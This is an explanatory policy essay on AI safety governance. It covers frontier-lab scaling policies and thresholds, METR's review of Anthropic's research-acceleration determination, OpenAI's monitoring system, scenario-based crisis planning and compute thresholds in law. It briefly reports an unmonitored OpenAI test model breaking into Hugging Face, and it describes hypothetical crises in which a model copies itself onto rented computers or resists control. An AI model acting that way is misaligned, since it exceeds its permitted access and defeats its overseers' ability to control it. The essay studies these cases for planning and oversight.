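The words "or expects" allowed Anthropic to make the November determination. The evidence from its existing models was not the basis for that decision. Anthropic relied instead on how fast it was advancing as a whole and on models still to come. The company's statements had changed quickly over the previous two weeks.

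| Date | Document | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed one until afterwards in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
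| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. The last two statements are consistent because they concern different things. Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic did not think it met the threshold by the other route either. The filing was about the speed of the company's whole research programme and the models it expected to build next.

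The evidence already put the acceleration of AI progress close to the threshold of a factor of two. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators suggested a factor of less than two. METR, which saw a private version of the report, thought the public one understated the acceleration and calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97. In Anthropic's example, where effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth and a factor of two would mean 81-fold, but nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish them.

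METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then. METR's separate estimate of a twofold speed-up was too uncertain to settle the matter, and it covers less than the threshold does. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the estimate applies to "well specified tasks", while Anthropic's definition refers to AI capabilities as a whole.

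The practical consequences are unclear. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and what the determination meant. The measures its policy plans for this threshold include stronger internal testing of its filters, which it had finished, and "eyes on everything", one of the main safeguards. Anthropic had a public roadmap, but "eyes on everything" was not due until seven weeks after the threshold was reached.

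Some duties also depend on a model having crossed the threshold. Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. If Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold and the determination rests on later models, Anthropic may have met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers this duty. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead also covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop", but it applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that its competitors are not about to do the same.

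### What a forecast can trigger that a test cannot

A threshold that a forecast can trigger gives a company more time, because staff can measure faster progress only after it has produced better models, months after the research behind them. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from such lagging indicators.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's models normally gain one point a month on an ability index, and that the measured gain between two dates may be off by up to six points. If the rate doubles, the extra gain after six months is six points, which is no larger than the possible error, so the company cannot yet be sure that anything has changed. By then its models have made a year's progress at the old rate. A company that acts on a forecast could have begun building safeguards at the start of those six months or earlier.

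This puts the start-date rule from the section on planning horizons into a policy. A forecast also covers models that nobody can test because they do not exist yet, and it is less vulnerable to a model hiding its abilities in a particular test.

The main drawback is that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusion. When a company announces a test result, an evaluator such as METR can at least repeat the test or inspect the data. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models during its assessment, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the public can see very little of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

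Forecasts can also be wrong in ways that benefit the forecaster. A company about to sell shares might want investors to believe that its research is speeding up. It might also disclose a risk early to protect itself from lawsuits if the harm later occurs. No public evidence shows that either motive affected Anthropic's decision, but a forecast gives readers less protection against such motives than a test does.

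A forecast trigger also needs a way to be proved wrong. A company can recheck a test result that shows a model has an ability. But if it forecasts an acceleration that never comes, it could go on expecting it indefinitely, or quietly withdraw the determination when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing a rough range and a date, so that anyone could score the forecast. For instance, it could say that it expects progress to reach a certain multiple of the old rate by the following summer.

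The two kinds of trigger suit different measures. A company can reasonably start building a monitoring system on a forecast with a 60% chance of being right, because it loses only some money and staff time if the forecast is wrong. It would want firmer evidence before withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

### OpenAI reaches the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI had to confront an unfinished part of its framework when it found that its coming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under the 2025 framework, that level broadly meant that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused work on Astra and announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. The company had concluded that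 the text, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

Pressure also grew after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A rule that requires monitoring only for models judged dangerous will fail when a company underestimates a model's danger, which is when monitoring matters most.

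OpenAI's new monitoring system uses classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes each token, and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI made the system compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August it had also used the system whenever Astra used tools. Because the requirement depends on a model's general ability, staff no longer have to recognise a specific danger before they switch the monitoring on.

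The monitoring reportedly requires about 20% more computing power. If a company has a fixed number of chips and every operation needs 20% more computing power, it can do about 17% less work (1 − 1/1.2). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, making up that loss takes about a month. The true delay should be shorter, since the monitoring doesn't apply to everything OpenAI does. That is a modest delay for catching a model that is attacking another company, though a competitor that skips the monitoring would gain the same amount of time.

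The episode partly supports if-then commitments. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards, and it did pause. But it had not defined those safeguards while the level seemed distant, so it had to write them when a model might already have reached it. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyber capability and released both with safeguards. The AI Security Institute considers that its tests on simulated networks support the rating.

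### Did the companies weaken their rules?

Critics think companies keep their promises only while the promises require no sacrifice. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. They also accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done.

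The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the new text in more detail in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluding that almost no meaningful commitments remained about which models Anthropic would release. The company promises to make a good argument, then decides for itself whether it has done so. Mowshowitz did see some value in the regular risk reports, the roadmap and the need for approval from senior executives, the board and Anthropic's independent trust before big advances in capability.

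An early test of the new approach went badly for Anthropic. The company argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The case shows why it matters who judges the arguments, and also that outside review can work, because METR published its disagreement.

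Companies reply that rules written years ahead proved unworkable, or too burdensome to follow unless competitors did the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their rules partly conditional on what competitors did before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

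Anthropic publishes the changes between its versions, so readers can compare both claims with the text.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer gap between scheduled tests and no fixed margin; the autonomy threshold now prompts more tests instead of stronger safeguards | New threshold for AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
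| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Roadmap, risk reports, and outside review in some cases |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | Doubling researchers' productivity clearly does not meet the research threshold | |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | | Independent trust can request outside review |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady overall progress does not meet the research threshold, however much AI contributes; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report |

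Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and is harder to place in either column.

The critics are right about the direction of the most important changes. Anthropic has weakened its promises to stop, although it has made stronger promises to share information. Outsiders now learn much more about its models than they did in 2023, but they can rely less on the company to withhold one.

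The timing also gives the critics some support. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its level 3 security standard the same month it first applied level 3 safeguards. It argued that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round its filters, and that a few employees able to steal a model therefore made little difference. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one in version 3.0 of its policy.

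Anthropic's claim that some rules were unworkable is strongest for the technical details. The company reported in 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict that confidently. It had also finished one round of tests three days late to improve their quality. These are ordinary problems with a new procedure, and leaving the rules unchanged would have meant following rules the company knew were poor.

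The same argument does less to justify dropping the general promise to pause. Anthropic reported that the level 3 safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and that the policy had led it to build better filters. The difficulty it described was with higher levels, which it had not yet reached. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed its most important commitment based on a forecast, as it later did with its research threshold.

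That forecast may have been right. Pausing alone would do little good if less careful companies then set the pace of development, and Anthropic was open about the change before a model made a decision necessary. But Anthropic also had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, and would find the case against pausing alone persuasive whether or not it was correct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

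Neither side's account neatly fits the research threshold. Mowshowitz notes that its definition has become more specific, and both the April and July revisions resolved ambiguities in ways that made it harder to meet. Yet Anthropic declared the harder version met only four months later. The definition left Anthropic several ways to argue that it had not crossed the threshold, and METR's researchers mostly leaned towards thinking that it had not done so by July. However, the admission had less serious consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under a promise to pause. Anthropic did decide later that month to delay training its next model, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as the company's own choice.

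## Planning that does not depend on a forecast

Anthropic relied on its own forecast when it declared its research threshold met. A government often has to decide what to prepare for without a forecast that its ministers, advisers and critics would all accept.

Officials usually predict and then act. They rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top of the list. This works well for house fires, because decades of records show how often they happen. Without such records, officials can prepare thoroughly for one disaster and then face a different one.

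### Britain's influenza plan

Britain made this mistake before COVID-19. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's risk assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, the scenario for an influenza pandemic had 820,000 deaths in the UK, while the scenario for a new disease other than influenza had 200. Officials assumed that the influenza scenario could represent every kind of pandemic. They based the other scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide.

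COVID-19 was a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, so it matched neither scenario. By June 2023 it had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, far fewer than the influenza scenario allowed for, but officials had prepared the wrong measures. The country had too few tests and no system that it could scale up to trace people's contacts and isolate them. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

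The figure of 200 deaths also made the risk seem better understood than it was. The expert committee advising the health department had called a new infectious disease "likely", but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further, so officials used numbers from SARS.

Hallett disagreed with witnesses who told the inquiry that nobody could have foreseen COVID-19, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies unit from 2016 to 2020, offered the better defence that no government can plan for everything and that the unit lacked the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. It aimed instead to build capabilities that it could adapt quickly in a crisis. That was sensible, but officials had used too few scenarios to work out which capabilities they needed.

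### Testing a policy against many futures

The expert committee faced deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) add in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* that people may also disagree about which outcomes are better. With AI, forecasters disagree about the chance of very fast progress and about whether each doubling of task length is equally hard, and people disagree about how much safety is worth giving up for faster medical research.

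Lempert and colleagues, who worked at RAND, proposed a method called robust decision making. Planners stop asking what will happen and look for a policy that would do acceptably well in most of the futures that could happen. The method has five steps:

1. Planners list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they cannot control and the measures by which they would judge success. They also describe how these might affect one another.
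2. A computer combines the uncertainties into a large set of futures and calculates how each policy would do in each one. The set may contain hundreds of cases or millions.
3. Planners pick a promising policy, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails.
4. Planners change the policy to deal with those failures, or add a new one, and repeat the search.
5. They choose a policy that does acceptably in most futures, and record the ones in which it would still do badly.

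Which futures planners consider matters more than how accurate each one is. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that could ruin the policy. Planners can strike out an impossible case later, but if a case is missing, nobody looks for the weakness it would have revealed. Britain's two disease scenarios left this kind of gap.

The RAND team tried the method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century and found that no fixed policy was robust, but that policies that changed with events did better. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but stops the cost from rising too high.

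### A regret table

Planners can compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best one available in the same future. If C(p, f) is the total cost of policy p in future f, then

regret(p, f) = C(p, f) − (lowest cost of any policy in f)

Suppose a government wants to protect hospitals from attacks by AI agents over the next five years. It can wait until attacks begin, build a full defence now, or build in stages, starting with a small team and standing contracts with security firms and expanding if the threat grows. The table gives invented costs in millions of pounds, counting both spending and damage, with the regret in brackets.

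| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (0) | 400 (280) | 280 |
| Build in stages | 30 (30) | 60 (20) | 150 (30) | 30 |
| Build everything now | 100 (100) | 100 (60) | 120 (0) | 100 |

If ministers plan only for steady progress because they think it is most likely, they will wait. The minimax-regret rule favours building in stages instead. A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the best policy for a given future, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Building in stages costs at most £30 million more than the best policy in any of the three futures, though it is never the best policy itself.

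Ministers who have rough probabilities can check how much their choice of policy depends on them. If they give slow progress a 30% chance, steady progress 50% and fast progress 20%, waiting costs £100 million on average, staging £69 million and building everything £104 million. Staging has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of fast progress is between about 11% and 57%, however ministers divide the rest between slow and steady. An adviser who puts that chance at 15% and another who puts it at 50% can therefore agree on staging without agreeing on the forecast.

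### Knowing when to change course

Building in stages works only if the government adds each stage in time. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) develops a method for planning such changes in Dutch water management. Planners first define success, for instance as no floods and enough fresh water for a century. They then list possible actions and estimate a "sell-by date" for each, when it will stop meeting those objectives. The date differs between scenarios, and a rough range is enough.

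Planners join the actions into pathways, switching to a new action when the previous one no longer meets the targets. They draw the pathways like a metro map, with stations marking the points where a planner can switch. In one illustrative map, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and switching to action B gains only about five more. Actions A and D last a century in every scenario, and C does in all but one. A planner might still choose C if it is cheaper, as long as a switch to another action remains possible.

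The map also shows which choices rule out others. Haasnoot and colleagues did a simplified study of the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. They estimated that the existing plan would work for about 30 years, and that improvements to it would add about ten more. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise with it and build higher dikes, or hold the lake level down with large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store extra water.

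Finally, planners choose signposts, which are observable events that would prompt them to change course. A signpost is like an if-then commitment, but it can apply to a whole plan and can be based on anything from sea level to public spending. Planners decide which actions to take now, including those that keep later options open, and which to leave until a signpost appears.

AI capabilities change much faster than sea level, so planners have less time to react to a signpost. Suppose the government's small team can cope until AI agents can carry out attacks that would take an expert 160 hours, and expanding the team takes eight months. If the length of attack that agents can carry out doubles every four months, the signpost has to be at 40 hours, two doublings earlier. If it doubles every two months, the signpost has to be at 10 hours, and a signpost at 40 would give the government only half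 the time it needs. The government therefore still has to consider how fast capabilities might grow. It can set the signpost for the fastest growth it considers plausible, accepting that it will expand the team too early if growth is slower.

Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to leave a hard choice to somebody else. A government can guard against this by deciding in advance who will act on each signpost and with what money.

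### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in August 2026. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in each crisis, rather than ranking crises by likelihood. Their pilot covered four classes of threat, each described with three yes-or-no axes.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do only a few hold the capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun improving itself? |
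| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Does AI act without human approval? |
| AI-assisted biological harm | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Do only a few hold the capability? |
| AI-assisted cyber harm | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few hold the capability? | Does AI act without human approval? |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, so four classes could give 32 scenarios. The team reports 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another. Where several published scenarios fitted the same combination, it kept the most severe one. The axes are meant to limit a bias that affected an earlier American exercise, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism and skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

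Each of the team's 65 government capabilities, of which it had time to rate only 13, pairs an action with a target, such as containing a threat by acting on computing power. Raters put each capability through three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales. Here is how they might rate the power to shut down rented computers after an unreleased model has copied itself onto them, with invented answers:

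- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this power? Yes.
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation? No, because officials would first need legal authority and contacts at the cloud companies.
- Necessary: would the response fail without it? Yes, if nothing else can stop the copies.
- Effectiveness: 3 out of 3, because it would change the course of the crisis.
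- Externalities, meaning the harm done by the action itself: 2 out of 3, because other customers would lose service.

The order in which to buy capabilities depends on what a government wants, so the ratings alone can't determine it. The team therefore ranked the capabilities under five decision rules, by the share of scenarios in which each capability met the rule.

| Rule | When a capability counts |
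|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

Most rules gave nearly the same ranking. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under almost all of them. The exception was the "decisive only" rule. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use came first, counting in 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions counted in 4%.

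Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this agreement holds up, a government could act before it settles how much risk to accept. But some of the agreement comes from how the rules are set. Four of the five use the same minimum for effectiveness, and the fifth, which uses a higher one, is the only rule that gave a different order. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence for working on coordination first than for the idea that strategy hardly matters.

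Coordination also takes few resources. The team recommends naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts already exist with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. In the past, including in the financial crash of 2007–08 and COVID-19, governments built such networks after the crisis had begun.

The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and none of the 12 had a substitute.

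The team acknowledges weaknesses in these numbers. Its own members did the rating and had to guess where no state has ever acted. Another team might choose different threats and axes. The team also chose to weight every scenario equally, so a type of crisis that appears more often in the set counts for more. The method produces a rough order of priorities rather than a budget. It doesn't measure what any particular country can already do or provide signposts for when to invest. A full version with several raters would take thousands of judgements, and Mengesha and colleagues see experts' time as the main obstacle.

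### Scenarios that cover several speeds

A government that wants to test its policies this way needs a set of scenarios. The UK has one in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026). Its five scenarios cover three speeds of progress, and it gives no likelihood for any of them.

| Progress to 2030 | Scenario | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | Limited use of AI, few job losses, most harms contained |
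| Slows | Open Frontier | Freely available models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Continues | Augmented Growth | An economic boom, with people still overseeing most tasks |
| Continues | Transformation Economy | Mostly safe systems that replace many office workers |
| Takes off | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and resists control |

The scenarios differ in capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. They extend beyond the two years that the UK's national risk assessment allows for malicious risks. They leave out any UK government response so that a department can consider how its own policy would perform in each. A department that plans to retrain office workers, for example, could check whether the scheme would be too large in Slow Burn and too slow in Transformation Economy.

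For the first edition of the scenarios, the Government Office for Science defined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Five scenarios are easy to use in a workshop, but they give far fewer chances to find a policy's weak point than a computer search through thousands of cases.

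Scenarios also go out of date. The office developed the first edition in 2023, published it in April 2025 and had to rewrite every narrative for 2026. Slow Burn, one of the new narratives, may already need changing. It describes AI as still limited at producing new insights in 2030, but AI has already solved famous open problems in mathematics.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar set. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* contains four scenarios, which range from a plateau to faster progress. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws on them for a framework that ministries, courts and other public bodies could use whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. It has six layers, which a tax office with an AI agent that checks returns might apply like this:

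1. Staff track what new models can do, including how long they can work without help.
2. They grade each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the work and how easily they could undo a mistake.
3. They set conditions in advance, such as suspending the agent if wrongful penalties pass a certain number.
4. They combine several safeguards, such as access limits, activity logs and human checks.
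5. Managers redesign jobs around the agent, decide who answers for its errors and give taxpayers a way to appeal.
6. The office reviews all of this every three or six months.

If progress slows, the office can still use the record-keeping and appeals it has paid for. If progress speeds up, the conditions in the third layer tighten its controls before the next review. The review cycle depends more on speed, because at the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that agents can finish would more than triple in six months. The framework is designed to cope with all three speeds, but Xavier has not tested it in a real institution.

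### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should not base drastic measures on contested predictions of superintelligence. Their main example is restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, which might help if AI were about to escape human control. If AI is a more ordinary technology, the restriction would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems that could all fail in the same way.

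Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Governments can build it by hiring technical experts, collecting incident reports, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. These measures help in many futures and do little damage in the rest, so they would show low regret in a regret table.

COVID-19 supports part of this argument. Hallett found that Britain entered the pandemic with high levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, and health and care services running near or beyond capacity. A healthier population and some spare hospital beds would have helped against almost any disease, including those nobody had predicted.

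The main reply is that some harms leave no time to adapt. People learn to resist fraud by seeing many small frauds, but they might get no second chance after the release of an engineered virus or the escape of a self-copying AI system. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this reply some tentative support, since governments seemed least able to improvise a response to a loss of control.

Even if the danger of losing control is itself a contested forecast, as Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, a planner can prepare for it without believing that it is likely, provided that the preparation is cheap and does little harm if the danger never appears. Legal authority to shut down rented computers in an emergency might meet that test if courts supervise its use. The disagreement is harder to resolve for measures that would help greatly in one future and do serious damage in another, such as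 a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. Ministers could badly regret either adopting or rejecting such a measure, so they have to judge which future worries them more.

### Who chooses the futures?

The regret table favoured building in stages only because of the three futures it included. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth, very fast progress, in which waiting costs £2,000 million, staging £900 million and building everything £500 million. Staging has a regret of £400 million in that future, while the largest regret from building everything is still £100 million. The minimax rule therefore now favours building everything, even if everyone thinks the new future has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

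Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can overreact to unlikely extremes and that participants can manipulate it. They use regret to find weaknesses for people to discuss, not to make the decision. Planners can reduce manipulation by publishing their axes before they collect scenarios, as the Mengesha team recommends. Hallett wants outside "red teams" to challenge the government's emergency plans regularly, and these teams could look for futures that officials have left out. These steps do not make the choice neutral, but they let critics see what the planners assumed.

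### Is a robust policy a timid one?

A policy that does acceptably in every future may not excel in any of them, and staging was not the best choice in any column of the original table. Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness does not suit everyone. An entrepreneur, or a leader who finds the present intolerable, may prefer a policy that does extremely well in a few futures.

But robust policies are not always cautious. With the fourth future added, the robust choice was to build everything at once. Planners should also count missed benefits as losses. If a health service bans AI diagnosis and the technology turns out to be safe, the regret includes the benefit that patients missed.

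Average outcomes are often a better guide when a government makes many similar choices and has usable probabilities. It can tolerate a large regret in one small programme because it will do well in others. It can't spread risk this way when a single loss would be too great to recover from.

### Paying for a long list

If each of the 65 capabilities cost £20 million a year, a made-up figure, the full list would cost £1.3 billion a year. A government would have to pay for some capabilities it never uses, even if preparing for a disaster costs far less than suffering one, as Hallett and the House of Lords committee both argue.

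A government can start with preparations that cost little and are useful in many scenarios, such as naming who is in charge. It can also use standing contracts and draft laws to keep the option to expand later, instead of paying for full capacity now. This would partly answer Hammond's complaint about resources, although someone still has to work through the scenarios.

However, buying a few capabilities at a time may not work against a loss of control. If a response needs 12 capabilities and none has a substitute, a government that has paid for only the cheapest six may have gained very little protection. It might do better to buy every capability needed for one such crisis than some of those needed for several. It could then run an exercise to test whether they work together.

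Evidence that these methods produce better plans will come slowly. Haasnoot and colleagues cite an earlier warning that no short-term result can prove a planning method works, and that watching one plan over time proves little without another plan to compare it with. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten years of work with pathways, but a method that suits rising seas may not suit AI capabilities that double in months. A government could get some evidence sooner by giving two teams the same AI crisis exercise, one with a plan built around the most likely scenario and the other with a plan tested against many. Neither team should know the details of the crisis until the exercise begins.

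## Keeping laws, standards and guidance up to date

A signpost is useful only if somebody can change the plan when it appears. A company can rewrite its policy quickly, as Anthropic did several times in 2026. Laws and published standards take longer because a legislature, agency or committee has to agree on new text. Their numbers usually go out of date first, and the number AI laws rely on most is the amount of compute used to train a model.

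### How a compute threshold ages

Legislators needed a way to identify the most powerful models before anyone had tested them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, explains why compute appealed to legislators. Developers can estimate it while budgeting for a training run, there are fairly standard methods for measuring it, and the data centre's operator may be able to check the figure. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26.

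As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, a model as able as one trained with 10^25 operations at the start needs, after t months,

10^25 × 2^(−t/h)

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

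| Halving time | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^22 |

EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, so the last column roughly describes the situation today. On the middle estimate, a developer can now use less than a twentieth of the compute to match the weakest model the threshold originally covered, and so stay below it.

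The halving time may have shortened since 2024. Cotra's reasoning about a doubled pace of AI progress implied that algorithms were improving three times as fast as before. If that applied to the whole industry, an eight-month halving time would fall to about 2.7 months, and a threshold would become as outdated in one year as it used to in three. This is a rough inference from conditions at one company, and other developers may be improving more slowly.

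Bommasani and colleagues list other reasons training compute is a misleading measure. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which doesn't count as training. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. The small model may need little compute of its own, and regulators then have to decide how much of the large model's compute to add to the small model's total.

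Rising budgets have the opposite effect, since they push more models over the threshold. Suppose a company trains its models with a tenth of the threshold compute and increases its compute fourfold each year. It will cross the threshold after about 20 months, even if it stays well behind the leaders. If the largest training runs also grow fourfold a year, a threshold set at the frontier will be one sixty-fourth of the frontier three years later.

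A regulator who wants to correct the number therefore has to decide what it is for. The table is based on an eight-month halving time and fourfold yearly growth in the largest runs.

| Purpose of the threshold | Figure after three years |
|---|---|
| Cover every model as able as the weakest one covered at first | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Keep the original number | 10^25 |
| Cover only models as close to the frontier as at first | 6.4 × 10^26 |

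The first and last figures differ by a factor of more than 1,400. The threshold should fall if the law is meant to address dangerous abilities, but rise if it is meant to monitor the few leading developers. Keeping it fixed serves neither purpose well, though it may be an acceptable compromise for a regulator with both aims.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

The smallest change is to keep a compute threshold but write a rate of decline into the law. A formula based on an eight-month halving time would lower 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^23 after three years. The lowered threshold would be about four times too low if the true halving time were 14 months, and about six times too high if it were 5 months. An unchanged threshold would be about 6 times too high in the first case and 147 times too high in the second. The formula would therefore track ability better than a fixed number even if its rate were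 wrong, as long as the true rate is within Epoch AI's range.

A falling threshold is difficult in practice because it soon covers small companies and universities. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if regulators use training compute, they should probably use it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. As an invented example, if 100 developers were above a lowered threshold and each had to run a short test costing £50,000, the tests would cost £5 million in total. Only developers whose models showed a worrying ability would take on the expensive duties.

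A law could also define the frontier by comparison with other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. Nobody has to update this definition, but what it covers depends on the speed of progress. At the original seven-month doubling time for task length, a system a year behind the best could finish tasks about a third as long as the best system could. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it could finish tasks about a tenth as long.

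Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the leading developers, and a moving definition suits that purpose. It would work less well in a law on dangerous abilities. A model that could help someone attack a power grid would no longer meet the definition after a year or so, because rivals had improved, even if the grid was no safer. Its developer also could not be sure before training whether the model would qualify, since that depends partly on what other companies release.

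Some legislators have preferred thresholds based on money or numbers of people. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A spending threshold goes out of date faster than a compute threshold because the price of computation falls as well as the amount needed. If the price halves every 30 months (an invented figure) and the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, the cost of that ability halves every 6.3 months (1 / (1/8 + 1/30)). After three years, $1.9 million would buy what once cost $100 million.

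Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on general measures of company size, such as the number of staff. A staff threshold could miss a fairly small organisation that builds an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and it would cover large, old companies that are only experimenting with AI. But a size threshold is reasonable if the purpose is to spare start-ups paperwork.

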